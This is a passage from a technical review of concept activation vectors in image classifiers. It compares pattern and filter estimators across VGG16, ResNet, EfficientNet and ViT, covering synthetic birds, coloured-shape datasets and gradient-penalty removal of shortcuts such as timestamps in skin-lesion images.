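where c is the average cosine between the known directions of two different pairs. (The paper does not calculate this.) If the timestamp moves different images in directions whose typical cosine is 0.25, no concept vector can exceed an alignment of 0.5. An estimate of 0.45 in that network would be nearly perfect, whereas 0.6 in a network with a ceiling of 0.9 would be mediocre. The ceiling can also change from layer to layer. Adding a constant to every pixel shifts the output of the first convolution by the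 same amount for every image, at least away from the edges and before any activation function, so for brightness the ceiling starts near 1. A timestamp replaces the pixels underneath it, so its effect depends on the skin behind it from the start.

The second reason is the number of dimensions. One of the paper's figures labels each concept vector's largest entries by channel, which suggests that the vectors have one entry per channel rather than one per channel and position. VGG16's vectors would then have 64 entries in the first layers and 512 in the last, so the cosine expected by chance would fall from 0.125 to 0.044 along a single curve. In the last layer of ResNet50 it would be 0.022, half of ResNet18's value.

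The same figure shows which images the labelled channels respond to. The channels with the largest entries in the pattern vector respond to the timestamp, while those with the largest entries in the filter vector mostly respond to something else. This illustrates the problem but adds little evidence, because the size of a filter's weight doesn't indicate where the signal is, as the heartbeat example showed. The size of an entry also depends on the scale of its channel.

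There is less evidence for transformers. Pahde and colleagues measured alignment in ViT and Swin only as part of their test of rescaling, at a single late layer in each. They call it the last convolutional layer, but the standard vision transformer has only one convolution, which cuts the image into patches at the input. They presumably mean the last fully connected layer, which they used in their other ViT experiments. The pattern vector had the higher alignment in both networks, which is some evidence that the ranking isn't peculiar to convolution, but the test leaves out most of what is distinctive about transformers. For example, if residual connections preserve early distractors, the filter vector's error should persist from layer to layer in ViT, and measuring a single layer cannot show whether it does.

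### Centring and rescaling

Pahde and colleagues ran the rescaling test on all nine networks. Before estimating the vectors, they subtracted each activation dimension's mean (centring), divided each dimension by its maximum (max-scaling), or did both. Rescaling improved the filter vectors, but the pattern vector still had higher alignment in every network, with or without this preparation.

Centring should make almost no difference, because shifting all the activations by the same amount doesn't change the difference between two group means, and a classifier can absorb the shift in its constant term. Any real gain for the filter vectors should therefore come from max-scaling. But if the classifier was unregularised, converting its weights back to the original coordinates recovers the old filter. So the gain probably arose either because the vectors were compared with the known direction in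 the rescaled coordinates, where the dimensions are more equal in scale, or because the classifier was regularised and scaling made the penalty affect all the dimensions more evenly.

In both cases, part of the filter vector's error comes from the scale of the activations. A comparison of filter vectors across networks should therefore rescale the activations first, to remove differences that are due only to scale. However, rescaling did not close the gap between the filter vector and the pattern vector. We would expect this if the distractors are correlated across dimensions.

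The pattern vector's alignment with the known direction stayed stable under rescaling, which is not mathematically guaranteed. Rescaling multiplies corresponding entries of the two vectors by the same factors, but the angle between them can still change unless they already point in the same direction. The stable alignment suggests that the vectors were already close, or that the channels' scales were not very different.

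### Tests of what causes the error

Pahde and colleagues also tried to link the error of filter vectors to the two mechanisms in the toy example, unequal scales and a rotated distractor. They used VGG16, ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0, with both marks.

To test for unequal scales, they plotted, for each dimension, the gap between the concept vector's entry and the known direction's entry against the dimension's variance. In all the experiments, the gap grew with the variance for filter vectors but not for pattern vectors.

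This fits the theory, because a filter divides by the variance and so gives too little weight to the dimensions that vary most. But a poor estimate of almost any kind could produce the same plot. As an illustration (the figures are not from the paper), suppose the mark is equally easy to detect in each of 100 dimensions, and one of them is stretched tenfold. With every vector scaled to length 1, the signal's entry is 0.71 in the stretched dimension and 0.07 in each of the others. The ideal filter's entries are 0.01 and 0.10, so the two differ by 0.70 in the stretched dimension and 0.03 elsewhere. A vector unrelated to the mark, with entries of 0.1 and random signs, differs from the signal by about 0.71 and 0.10 on average. Its gap is also largest in the high-variance dimension, because the signal's entry is largest there. A sharper test would check whether the filter's entry divided by the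 signal's entry is inversely proportional to the variance. The theory predicts this when the dimensions are uncorrelated, and a random vector wouldn't show it.

To test for a rotated distractor, they ran a principal component analysis on the activations of the unmarked images to find the direction along which those activations vary most. This direction is a reasonable candidate for the main distractor because none of the images contains the mark. They then computed the cosine between this direction and each concept vector.

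In the toy example, with the distractor at 45° and σ = 0.5, the signal and the pattern vector both have a cosine of 0.71 with the distractor, while the filter vector has a cosine of only 0.20. A filter that has turned away from a distractor should be nearly perpendicular to it. But in hundreds of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so a cosine near zero for the filter means little on its own. If the known direction has a clearly larger cosine with the same distractor, the filter must have turned away from it. If the known direction is also perpendicular to the main distractor, that distractor has no effect on the filter, and the error must come from weaker distractors.

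### Fewer examples and wrong labels

In practice, an analyst may know of only a few images that contain a shortcut, and some of those may be mislabeled. Pahde and colleagues simulated both problems, but only for the timestamp in the penultimate layer of VGG16.

With fewer marked images, the pattern vector remained more accurate than the filter vectors. As more unmarked images were mislabelled as marked, the filter vectors deteriorated rapidly, while the pattern vector hardly changed.

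The mathematics suggests that something other than distractors caused the second result. Suppose that a random fraction q of the images labelled "marked" have no mark. The expected difference between the group means shrinks to (1 − q) times its former length but keeps its direction, which explains the result for the pattern vector. The ideal filter also keeps its direction. Wrong labels don't change the activations, so the covariance of all the data stays the same, while the covariance between activations and labels shrinks by a constant factor. A least-squares classifier multiplies the inverse of the data covariance by the covariance between activations and labels, so only the length of its weight vector changes. With unlimited data, random labelling errors would therefore change neither vector's direction (the paper does not include this calculation).

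The filter vectors must therefore have deteriorated because the data were limited. The difference between two means has a sampling error proportional to √v along an axis with variance v. The filter divides this by v, so the error becomes proportional to 1/√v and grows large along axes where the activations barely vary. In a layer with many dimensions and few images, a classifier can also fit most of the wrong labels, but its boundary has to turn away from the signal. Both problems get worse with more dimensions per example, so the size of the effect in VGG16 may not carry over to a network of a different width, even if the ranking does.

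The pattern vector also has sampling error. By the previous section's reasoning, if the noise in each dimension were half as large as the whole signal, 45 marked images and a very large comparison set would give a typical alignment of only about 0.5 in a 512-dimensional layer. Systematic labelling errors would also tilt the vector. If an analyst mistook rulers for timestamps, the "marked" group would contain extra rulers, and the difference between the means would point partly towards "ruler".

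### Does the known direction favour the pattern vector?

The known direction and the pattern vector are both differences between activations with and without the mark, so one could object that the pattern vector was bound to align best with the known direction.

The pattern vector's advantage with plenty of data follows largely from the definitions, so the experiments could not easily have come out the other way. Averaging the known directions before scaling them gives the mean of the marked images minus the mean of the same images without the mark. A pattern vector estimates the same quantity from two groups of different images. If chance alone decides which images carry the mark, the pattern vector converges on that average as the number of images grows. In a drug trial, the difference between randomly assigned groups estimates the drug's average effect in the same way.

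But the filter vector could have matched the pattern vector on this test. When the signal is an eigenvector of the within-group covariance, the two vectors coincide and would score equally. How far real activations are from this case has to be measured. The pattern vector could also have done badly if sampling error had overwhelmed it, or if a broad comparison set had mixed the diagnosis into it, since the marks are all in one class.

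Pahde and colleagues also applied CRAFT, which breaks activations down into recurring components without using labels, to VGG16 on the skin images with timestamps. CRAFT's best direction had a higher alignment than the SVM's vector, though a lower one than the pattern vector. CRAFT doesn't compute a difference between means, so the measure evidently doesn't give high scores only to methods that do. This evidence is limited, however, because CRAFT's best direction was chosen from several as the closest to the known direction, while the SVM produced only one vector.

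To avoid the objection, a test has to judge a concept vector by something other than its angle to a difference of activations. One such test uses synthetic bird images designed so that a network must use a certain body part, which means a TCAV score of "no influence" is wrong. Pahde and colleagues also have networks unlearn the planted marks, then measure accuracy on marked images and how much the prediction still depends on the marked area. Neither measure uses the known direction, but the TCAV score they report alongside them does, so the objection still applies to that score. For language models, *AXBENCH* (2025) tests methods by how well they detect a concept in labelled text and by how another model rates the text produced when they are used to steer the output.

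## Synthetic birds and shapes, and where in the image a concept vector responds

Synthetic images let researchers decide which features a network has to use, so they can recognise a wrong TCAV score without knowing the signal direction. Pahde and colleagues ran such a test with synthetic birds. Nicolson and colleagues used coloured shapes to study how concept vectors change with the layer, the other concepts in the data and position in the image.

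### Ten classes of bird

The FunnyBirds framework assembles birds from five parts, with a choice of 4 beaks, 3 eyes, 4 feet, 9 tails and 6 wings. Pahde and colleagues defined ten classes, each by a single part. Four classes each have a particular yellow beak, and the other six each have one of two wing shapes in red, green or blue. The other parts are random in each image. Each class has 500 training images and 100 test images.

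The design may have a flaw. The counts above multiply to 2,592, the number of possible birds given in the paper, so the six wings must already include the three colours. The ten defining parts would then be every beak and every wing in the framework. The paper mentions no restriction on the random draw. Without one, each bird would have both a defining beak and a defining wing, and a network could classify at most 60% of the images correctly, by always choosing the wing's class. The TCAV test would still make sense, because the beak would remain the only evidence for a beak class.

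To measure the signal direction, Pahde and colleagues replaced the part that defines the concept with a random alternative and kept the rest of the bird unchanged. The direction therefore represents the difference between, say, two beaks, and varies with the replacement, which limits how well any single vector can align with it. If the four beaks had perpendicular directions of equal length, the maximum alignment would be √(2/3), or about 0.82, for a beak and 0.77 for a wing (these figures are not in the paper).

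Pattern vectors had significantly higher alignment than filter vectors at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, and filter vectors had higher separability. ResNet18, ResNeXt50, ReXNet100 and the two EfficientNets showed the same trend. So the ranking from the medical images also holds for a feature that the network needs for its task. But the random parts in FunnyBirds are easy distractors for a pattern vector, because they vary independently of the defining part. FunnyBirds does not test pattern vectors against distractors correlated with the concept.

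### TCAV scores and the ResNet18 exception

For each class, Pahde and colleagues computed a TCAV score for the defining part at the last convolutional layer. They report the score's distance from 0.5, averaged over the ten classes, so the maximum is 0.5. Pattern vectors reached this maximum in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, while filter vectors scored lower.

Most of the filter vectors classified unseen images with over 90% accuracy, so poor classification was not the reason. Each vector was also computed 500 times from different random subsets, and nearly all the scores, including those of filter vectors, differed significantly from 0.5. An analyst using filter vectors would therefore usually have detected that the part mattered but underestimated how consistently it did.

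Reporting the distance from 0.5 hides the sign. A vector that pointed the wrong way for every bird would score 0, meaning that the part makes its own class less likely in every image, but it would count as perfect because 0 is as far from 0.5 as the correct score of 1.

In ResNet18, every estimator reached the maximum. Pahde and colleagues attribute this to where the network is sensitive to the concept. An image's sensitivity is the sum over all positions in the layer. In VGG16, a filter vector produced negative values at positions away from the wing, and in some images these outweighed the positive values on the wing. In ResNet18, sensitivity was positive at all 7 × 7 positions, so noise in irrelevant regions was less likely to change the sign of the sum. ResNeXt50 and ReXNet100 behaved similarly.

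Suppose a wing covers 4 of 49 positions and contributes 0.5 at each, for a total of 2. If a filter vector points partly towards a distractor and this adds −0.05 at each of the other 45 positions, or −2.25 altogether, the net sensitivity flips from positive to negative (−0.25). The table shows the net sensitivities, using invented numbers.

| Effect of the wing | Vector | Each of 4 wing positions | Each of 45 other positions | Sum |
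|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on the wing, total 2 | pattern | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Only on the wing, total 2 | filter | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Spread evenly, total 4.9 | filter | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.65 |
| Spread evenly, total 2 | filter | 0.041 | −0.009 | −0.25 |

The last row is a problem for the explanation because spreading the same total over more positions does not change the sum, and so cannot prevent a flip. Preventing one also requires the concept's total effect to be larger relative to the noise, and a map of where the sensitivity is positive does not show whether it is.

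A simpler explanation involves the layers after the activations. In a standard ResNet18, only averaging and one linear layer follow the last block. As noted earlier, any single vector then scores exactly 0 or 1, which is why Nicolson and colleagues excluded the equivalent layer from their ImageNet tests. Both scores are as far from 0.5 as possible, so even a random vector would look perfect.

The same fact could explain the map, because averaging makes the gradient identical at all 49 positions. If the concept vector has one entry per channel, as those of Pahde and colleagues appear to, the sensitivity must also be identical at every position, however small the wing is. VGG16 has several layers with activation functions after its last convolution, so its gradient varies between images and its scores can take any value from 0 to 1.

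Whether this explains the result depends on whether the researchers read ResNet18 before or after its final activation function, which the paper does not specify. Random vectors would be a good check, because if they also reached the maximum, the scores would give no information about the estimators. In either case, a perfect score does not show that a filter vector is accurate, because ResNet18's filter vectors had lower alignment than its pattern vectors on these same birds.

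The networks also differ in their use of residual connections, normalisation layers and optimiser, but these differences do not explain the exception on their own. EfficientNet-B0 matches ResNet18 on all three, yet its filter vectors fell short.

Pahde and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, but at a fully connected layer whose activations have no positions, so each image has a single sensitivity value instead of a map. Errors can still add up over the dimensions of the vector, but not over positions as in the example. Pahde and colleagues do not list the transformer among the networks that behaved like ResNet18. Comparing its score with VGG16's would mix the effect of the architecture with that of using a layer without positions.

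### Coloured shapes

Nicolson and colleagues designed their Elements dataset to control which concepts occur together and where they appear. Each image is 256 pixels square and contains four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. Each class is a combination of two or three of these properties, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and an image belongs to a class if any of its objects matches it. The simple version, with three colours, four shapes and three textures, has 69 classes. To recognise a striped triangle, a network has to detect that the stripes and the triangular shape belong to the same object.

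The main network for these images is a small convolutional network with six layers. Each layer has a convolution, normalisation and an activation function that sets negative values to zero. The network averages over positions before its final linear layer. It classified 99.98% of validation examples correctly on the standard version of the dataset. The study also uses a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and, for one preliminary experiment, a vision transformer.

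The researchers usually trained 30 vectors per concept, each with a different random comparison set. For "red", the concept examples contain four red objects of random shape and texture. All the concept vectors are filter vectors, not pattern vectors, so we can't tell from this study how much of the findings depends on the estimator.

### Disagreement between layers

A concept vector belongs to one layer, but analysts usually want to know about the whole network. We might hope that the vectors for one concept at two layers would do the same thing. Nicolson and colleagues make this precise. Let f be the computation between an earlier and a later layer, and let u and v be concept vectors at those layers. The vectors are consistent if adding u to the earlier activation a always has the same effect as adding v to the later one:

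$$f(a + u) = f(a) + v \quad \text{for every } a$$

They prove that, for a differentiable f, this is possible only if f is the sum of a linear function and a function that repeats with period u. Real networks are unlikely to have this form. For example, suppose a unit sets negative values to zero and u raises its input by 0.5. The output then rises by 0.5 for an input of 1, by 0.3 for an input of −0.2, and not at all for an input of −1, so no single v can match all three changes.

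This condition is stricter than TCAV requires, because TCAV uses only the sign of the response to a very small change. By the chain rule, the sensitivity to u at the earlier layer equals the sensitivity to Ju at the later one, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f for a given image. J differs between images, so no single v can equal Ju for all of them. But the two layers still give similar TCAV scores if the sensitivities to v and Ju usually have the same sign.

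To measure how inconsistent real vectors are, Nicolson and colleagues moved the activations at two layers of the ResNet-50 along each layer's "stripes" vector, by 1% of the average activation's length, and computed the distance between the results. The error was smaller than with random vectors, and smaller still when they optimised the later layer's vector to match the earlier one. It never reached zero, so the "stripes" vectors at different layers are related but not equivalent.

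The remaining difference between layers can change the conclusion. In the Elements network, the "cross" vector suggests that crosses make a prediction of "solid red squares" more likely at the fourth layer and less likely at the fifth. Accuracy was above 93% at every layer tested, so it does not show which layer to trust. In the ResNet-50 for skin cancer, described earlier, a ruler seemed to make a melanoma prediction more likely at one layer and less likely at a later one, although accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. That comparison is weak because the later layer was the network's last block, where the researchers themselves argue that single scores can only be 0 or 1.

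To measure how often layers disagree, Nicolson and colleagues compute the share of layers whose TCAV score is above the baseline from random vectors. They rescale this share so that 1 means all the layers are on the same side of the baseline and 0 means they are evenly split.

| | Elements, small convolutional network | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept–class pairs | 690 | 96 |
| Mean agreement | 0.841 | 0.868 |
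| Pairs at 0.5 or below | 23% | 14% |
| Pairs at 0 | 5.5% | 2.1% |

The researchers used eight layers of the ResNet-50, so the mean corresponds to about seven and a half of them agreeing. If each layer's result were a coin toss, the mean would be about 0.27 (neither calculation is in the paper). Layers agree much more often than they would by chance, but testing only one still carries a real risk of an unrepresentative answer. The small gap between the two networks is weak evidence about the effect of architecture, because their data, concepts and layers all differ.

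Nicolson and colleagues suggest that different layers represent different aspects of a concept. They generated images that strongly activate a concept vector. For "car", early layers of the ResNet-50 produced box-like shapes and later layers produced recognisable sections of cars. If so, a disagreement between layers may not be an error, since the network could respond differently to boxes and to cars. The disagreement could also arise because a filter vector tilts away from different distractors at each layer. Repeating the test with pattern vectors would help distinguish these explanations.

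GCAV, a method presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, tries to remove the disagreement between layers by merging their vectors. It compresses each layer's vector to a common length, combines them with an attention module, and converts the result back into a vector for each layer. Its training penalises variation in TCAV scores between layers and vectors that move too far from the originals. The tests used three convolutional networks, GoogleNet, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2, and the original scores varied widely between layers in all of them. In a test of whether "car" influences the class "cab", GCAV reduced the standard deviation across layers from 0.18 to 0.10, while the mean score rose from 0.61 to 0.69. For "human" and the class "groom", the standard deviation fell from 0.18 to 0.06 and the mean rose from 0.33 to 0.43.

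The training minimises variation directly, so lower variation was expected and does not show that the new scores are more accurate. When the developers removed the penalty for moving away from the original vectors, the scores at every layer collapsed to about 0.5, which made them consistent but uninformative. The mean score for stripes and zebras in GoogleNet also ranged from 0.51 to 0.84 depending on how the developers weighted the parts of the training objective, so an analyst could conclude from the same network that stripes have either no influence on "zebra" or a strong one.

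### Red triangles

Elements can also show what happens when the training data link two concepts. Nicolson and colleagues trained the same small architecture on three versions of the simple dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture is equally likely. In the second, only triangles can be red, but they can also be other colours. In the third, all triangles are red and all red objects are triangles.

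The cosine between the "red" and "triangle" vectors showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, it was almost as high as the cosine between two "red" vectors from different comparison sets. The architecture is the same throughout, so the difference comes from the data. If two concepts always occur together in a dataset, no estimator can determine from its examples which of them a vector represents.

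In the second version, TCAV also gave the "red" vector a high score for the class "striped triangles", even though that class depends only on stripes and triangles. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the vectors. Of the 5,000 test images, 2,374 contained a striped triangle and the network identified all of them, so the researchers consider it unlikely that the network used red.

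I don't think this follows, because red is a reliable clue in this dataset. A red striped object is always a triangle, so a network could use redness as extra evidence and still classify every image correctly. The high score may therefore be accurate. We could test this by showing the network a red striped square, which this version of the dataset never contains.

The vectors for mutually exclusive concepts, such as red, green and blue, often had negative cosines. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that training favours opposed directions for concepts that cannot occur together, so that "red" also means "not blue and not green". But the choice of comparison set could produce the same result. Suppose the network represents k colours along perpendicular directions of equal length. Random images contain an even mixture of colours, so the pattern vector for red is the red direction minus the average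 of all k directions. Any two such vectors have a cosine of

$$-\frac{1}{k-1}$$

This is −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. A filter vector would give the same result if the activations varied equally in all directions. The paper does not include this calculation. The negative cosines were indeed weaker in the version of Elements with more colours and shapes, which the researchers also attributed to the larger groups. The network may still use opposed directions, but these cosines are not good evidence that it does.

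### Flattened, pooled and token activations

So far, position has mattered only through the gradient, but Nicolson and colleagues estimate concept vectors that can themselves depend on position. They use unpooled, or flattened, activations, which have separate entries for each position. To see where a vector responds, they compute the length of its entries at each position, which they call the spatial norm. A position with a norm near zero contributes almost nothing to the TCAV score.

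When the concept examples had stripes only on the left, the norms were high on the left. When stripes could appear anywhere, the average over 30 vectors was uniform, but each vector had its own pattern that depended on the random comparison set. A single flattened vector can therefore seem to respond more to one part of the image only because of which comparison images the analyst sampled.

The skin cancer network is a more realistic case. Some photographs have black borders, and the vector for "dark borders" had high norms mainly along the top of the image. Nicolson and colleagues suspected that their examples were biased towards one side, so they flipped images at random and trained new vectors. Accuracy improved, but the norms remained lopsided in most layers. They conclude that the network itself represents dark borders asymmetrically. In the later layers, the norms varied less between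 positions, and accuracy for dark borders and dark corners fell.

Position can also affect the network's answer. Nicolson and colleagues added classes such as "striped triangles on the left" to Elements. For that class, the vectors for "stripes on the left" and "triangle on the left" had high TCAV scores, while the scores for the right-side versions often did not differ significantly from those of random vectors. This difference is correct because the class depends on location.

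The small convolutional network used for these classes averages over all positions before its output, so it can solve the task only if it has first converted "left" and "right" into differences between channels. Pooling an activation therefore does not guarantee a concept vector that ignores position, because pooling keeps any location information already in the channels.

Pooling does help with sampling error. Suppose a concept appears at one random position out of 49, and the noise at different positions is independent. A flattened pattern vector estimates the same channel entries separately at each position, using only about 1/49 of the concept examples each time. The pooled vector combines all the examples, so its ratio of signal to sampling error is seven times as high. If the concept always appears at the same position, the two ratios are equal. These are calculations from the simple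 model, not results from the paper. Flattening is useful for questions about location, but it requires many more examples when the object's position varies.

The choice also affects how we compare the two studies. The vectors of Pahde and colleagues appear to have one entry per channel, so spatial differences in their sensitivity maps come from the gradient. The spatial norms of Nicolson and colleagues depend only on the vector. A network could therefore have a uniform result on one measure and a localised result on the other.

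Transformers offer a similar choice. An analyst can concatenate all the patch tokens, average them or use only the class token. In a standard base-sized vision transformer with 196 patches and 768 dimensions per token, concatenating gives a vector with 150,528 entries, and the other options give one with 768. Patch tokens have positions, so we could compute the concept vector's norm at each one. Because of self-attention, however, a high norm would show where the vector responds to the concept, which may not be where the concept is in the image.

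Nicolson and colleagues fine-tuned one such transformer, ViT-B16, on the version of Elements with location classes. Its TCAV scores also differed between the left and right versions of a concept, but substantially less than those of a ResNet-50 tested on the same dataset. They call this evidence preliminary and leave the effect of architecture to future work. The smaller difference could come from self-attention, the choice of layer, or how they turned the tokens into a single activation. Estimating pooled and flattened vectors in both networks would narrow down the cause, because any difference between left and right that remains after pooling must come from the channels.

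## Removing a learned shortcut from convolutional networks and a vision transformer

Researchers can also test a concept vector by using it to correct a network. If a network relies on a timestamp to predict melanoma, an accurate vector for the timestamp should help remove this shortcut. Researchers then measure how accurately the corrected network classifies images with a timestamp. Unlike alignment, this measure doesn't use the known signal direction.

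Pahde and colleagues ran this test on four of their networks: VGG16, ResNet50, EfficientNet-B0 and ViT. In VGG16, the pattern vector worked far better against the timestamp than any filter vector, but in the other networks it was only slightly better than the best filter vector.

### Penalising the gradient along a concept vector

The repair method is Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues introduced in 2024. It starts from a trained network that relies on an unwanted mark.

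1. Choose a layer and record its activations for images with and without the mark.
2. Estimate a concept vector h for the mark from these activations.
3. Train the network a little longer, with a penalty for responding to changes along h.

If g is the gradient of the network's output at the chosen layer, the loss for one image is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,(g\cdot h)^2$$

L_class is the usual classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The product g·h is the sensitivity from TCAV, but here its size matters, not just its sign. The penalty is zero when a small step along h leaves the output unchanged.

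*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) advises taking all the images in the first step from one class. Otherwise the vector for the timestamp will point partly towards "melanoma", and the penalty will discourage the network from recognising the disease.

A small example shows what a wrong vector does. The mark moves the activation along (1, 0), and the second coordinate tracks a feature that the network ought to use. The pattern vector is (1, 0), while a distractor has turned the filter vector to (0.6, −0.8), an alignment of 0.6. If training makes the smallest change to the gradient that brings the penalty to zero, the new gradient is g − (g·h)h. (The example is not from the paper.)

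| Gradient before | After correction with pattern vector | After correction with filter vector |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.64, 0.48) |
| (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1.6, 1.2) |

The first number in each pair is the response to the mark. The pattern vector removes this response and leaves the response to the useful feature unchanged. In the first row, the filter vector removes only about a third of the response to the mark. In the second row, it makes the network more sensitive to the mark and less sensitive to the useful feature, even though the penalty is zero.

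An accurate vector doesn't guarantee success either. The penalty restricts only small steps, but a real timestamp moves the activation much further. The signal direction can also drift away from h if training changes the layers below. Delzer and Bender warn about this drift in P-ClArC, a related method that removes each activation's component along the vector, and advise freezing the earlier layers if the network needs further training.

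### Results for the timestamp

The table gives the accuracy of each network when every test image carries the timestamp. The last row gives the accuracy of the uncorrected network on clean images.

| Vector used for correction | VGG16 | ResNet50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Filter: lasso | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Filter: logistic regression | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
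| Filter: ridge regression | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Filter: SVM | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Pattern | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| None, clean images | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 |

About 18% of the skin images are melanomas, so a network that labelled every timestamped image "melanoma" would have an accuracy of about 0.18 on those images. Uncorrected VGG16's accuracy is not much higher. Correcting it with the pattern vector raises this accuracy to 0.69 and lowers accuracy on clean images by 0.02.

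The pattern vector has the highest accuracy in all four networks, but its lead is statistically significant only in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0. Its leads of 0.02 in ResNet50 and 0.01 in ViT could easily be due to chance. The standard errors in Pahde and colleagues' earlier preprint are about 0.01, as expected from sampling 2,500 test images. They probably don't include the variation from repeating the fine-tuning, so even the significant lead of 0.05 in EfficientNet-B0 is less certain than the standard errors suggest.

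The four networks range from 0.69 to 0.73 after correction with the pattern vector, and from 0.37 to 0.72 with the best filter vector. So the pattern vector's advantage varies mainly because the filter vectors perform so badly in VGG16.

Part of the reason for the smaller leads is that the other networks had less to recover. We can adjust for this by dividing each gain by the accuracy that the timestamp originally cost (these shares are not in the paper):

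| | VGG16 | ResNet50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost to the timestamp | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Share recovered, best filter | 17% | 53% | 38% | 24% |
| Share recovered, pattern | 76% | 59% | 53% | 29% |

VGG16 still stands out after the adjustment, so its heavy reliance on the timestamp can't fully explain the difference. Neither kind of vector recovers much of the loss in ViT. Some of the loss may be unrecoverable in any network, because a timestamp covers part of the photograph.

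Comparing the pattern vector with the best filter also overstates how well the filters perform, because the best of the four is picked after the test results are known. An analyst would have to choose in advance, and most choose an SVM. The pattern vector beats the SVM by 0.33 in VGG16, 0.03 in ResNet50, 0.07 in EfficientNet-B0 and 0.12 in ViT, so its advantage over the SVM is larger in the transformer than in two of the three convolutional networks.

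The SVM's vector lowered ViT's accuracy from 0.67 to 0.61. Two other measures also worsened. Pahde and colleagues estimated how much of each prediction depended on the timestamp's area, and the share rose from 0.15 to 0.22. They also computed a TCAV score with the known direction for each image, and its distance from 0.5 rose from 0.25 to the maximum of 0.50. The second row of the toy example shows one way this could happen.

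These measures are less useful for comparing the networks with each other. For convolutional networks, the researchers computed the share with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the layers and divides it among the neurons that produced it. For ViT they used SHAP, which divides a prediction among parts of the input. The share is 0.62 in uncorrected VGG16 and 0.15 in uncorrected ViT, but some of that difference may come from the method. Comparisons within one network are fairer. In VGG16, the pattern vector cut the share to 0.26, while no filter vector got it below 0.54. In ViT, the share stayed almost the same with the pattern vector, at 0.16.

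A more basic problem is that the TCAV score can understate a shortcut's effect. In uncorrected ResNet50, the score was only 0.04 away from 0.5, which analysts would normally read as almost no influence, but the timestamp lowered that network's accuracy from 0.85 to 0.51. A poor concept vector can't explain this, because the score used the known direction. Evidently, the sign of the network's response to a tiny change can be a poor predictor of the effect of a whole timestamp.

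### Results for brightness

For the X-rays, accuracy on clean images matters as much as accuracy on brightened ones. Each cell gives the clean figure first.

| Vector used for correction | VGG16 | ResNet50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 / 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.48 | 0.79 / 0.46 | 0.73 / 0.38 |
| Filter: lasso | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.77 / 0.53 | 0.79 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.39 |
| Filter: logistic regression | 0.72 / 0.63 | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.62 |
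| Filter: ridge regression | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.77 / 0.52 | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.48 |
| Filter: SVM | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.73 / 0.48 |
| Pattern | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.61 |

With the SVM's vector, VGG16 is about 0.70 accurate on both clean and brightened X-rays, so the added brightness no longer lowers its accuracy. But its accuracy on clean images has fallen by 0.09, so the penalty must have suppressed something useful as well as the shortcut. With the pattern vector, accuracy reaches 0.75 on brightened images and does not fall on clean ones.

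In EfficientNet-B0, logistic regression and the SVM match the pattern vector, and in ViT, logistic regression beats it by 0.01. This roughly matches the theory of distractors, because the natural variation in the X-rays' brightness should barely change a filter's direction. The pattern vector's lead over the best filter is smaller for brightness than for the timestamp in every network except ResNet50.

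But the theory doesn't explain why the filters' results vary in ViT, where logistic regression reaches 0.62 and lasso only 0.39, even though all four filters came from the same activations. Differences in regularisation are a likely reason. How well filter vectors work in a transformer therefore depends on the method used to fit them, even at one layer of one network.

ResNet50's accuracy on brightened images is at most 0.59 with any of the five vectors, compared with about 0.77 on clean images. With the pattern vector, the TCAV score for the known direction ends up 0.01 from 0.5, so the correction succeeded by that measure. The network may have stopped responding consistently to small changes in brightness while still responding to the larger change in the test images.

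### Band-aids, rulers and skin markers

The skin photographs also contain shortcuts that nobody planted, such as band-aids. To build a test set, Pahde and colleagues cut band-aids out of the photographs with automatically computed masks and pasted them onto clean images. They call this evaluation "error-prone" in the preprint.

The pasted band-aids reduced VGG16's accuracy from 0.83 to 0.75. The pattern vector raised it to 0.79 and the best filters to 0.78. In the other three networks, no vector changed accuracy by more than 0.01. The researchers attribute this to the band-aids' small effect on ResNet50 and EfficientNet-B0, which lost only 0.05. That explanation doesn't fit ViT, which lost 0.07, nearly as much as VGG16. The band-aids may have lowered ViT's accuracy by hiding part of the skin, which no correction could undo, or the penalty may have had too little effect at the layer used.

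Accuracy can also fail to reflect a change in what the network relies on. In ResNet50, the share of the prediction that depends on the band-aid fell from 0.34 to 0.22 with the pattern vector and to 0.24 with the logistic regression vector. In ViT, the share stayed at 0.10 with every vector, and the pattern vector moved the TCAV score further from 0.5, increasing the distance from 0.05 to 0.11.

The preprint also covers rulers and skin markers. With pasted rulers, Pahde and colleagues raised VGG16's accuracy from 0.72 to 0.79 using the pattern vector and to 0.77 using the best filters. With skin markers, accuracy stayed at 0.75 for every correction they tried. The pattern vector's large advantage in VGG16 is therefore specific to the timestamp, and its advantage for marks that occur naturally is at most 0.02.

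### Architecture and its rivals as explanations

Does VGG16's architecture cause its filter vectors to fail on the timestamp? There is a plausible mechanism: VGG16, unlike the other three, has no normalisation layers, so unequal scales may tilt its filters more. But several other things differ too:

- **Starting reliance.** The timestamp cost VGG16 far more accuracy than it cost the others, which left more room for a good vector to show its worth.
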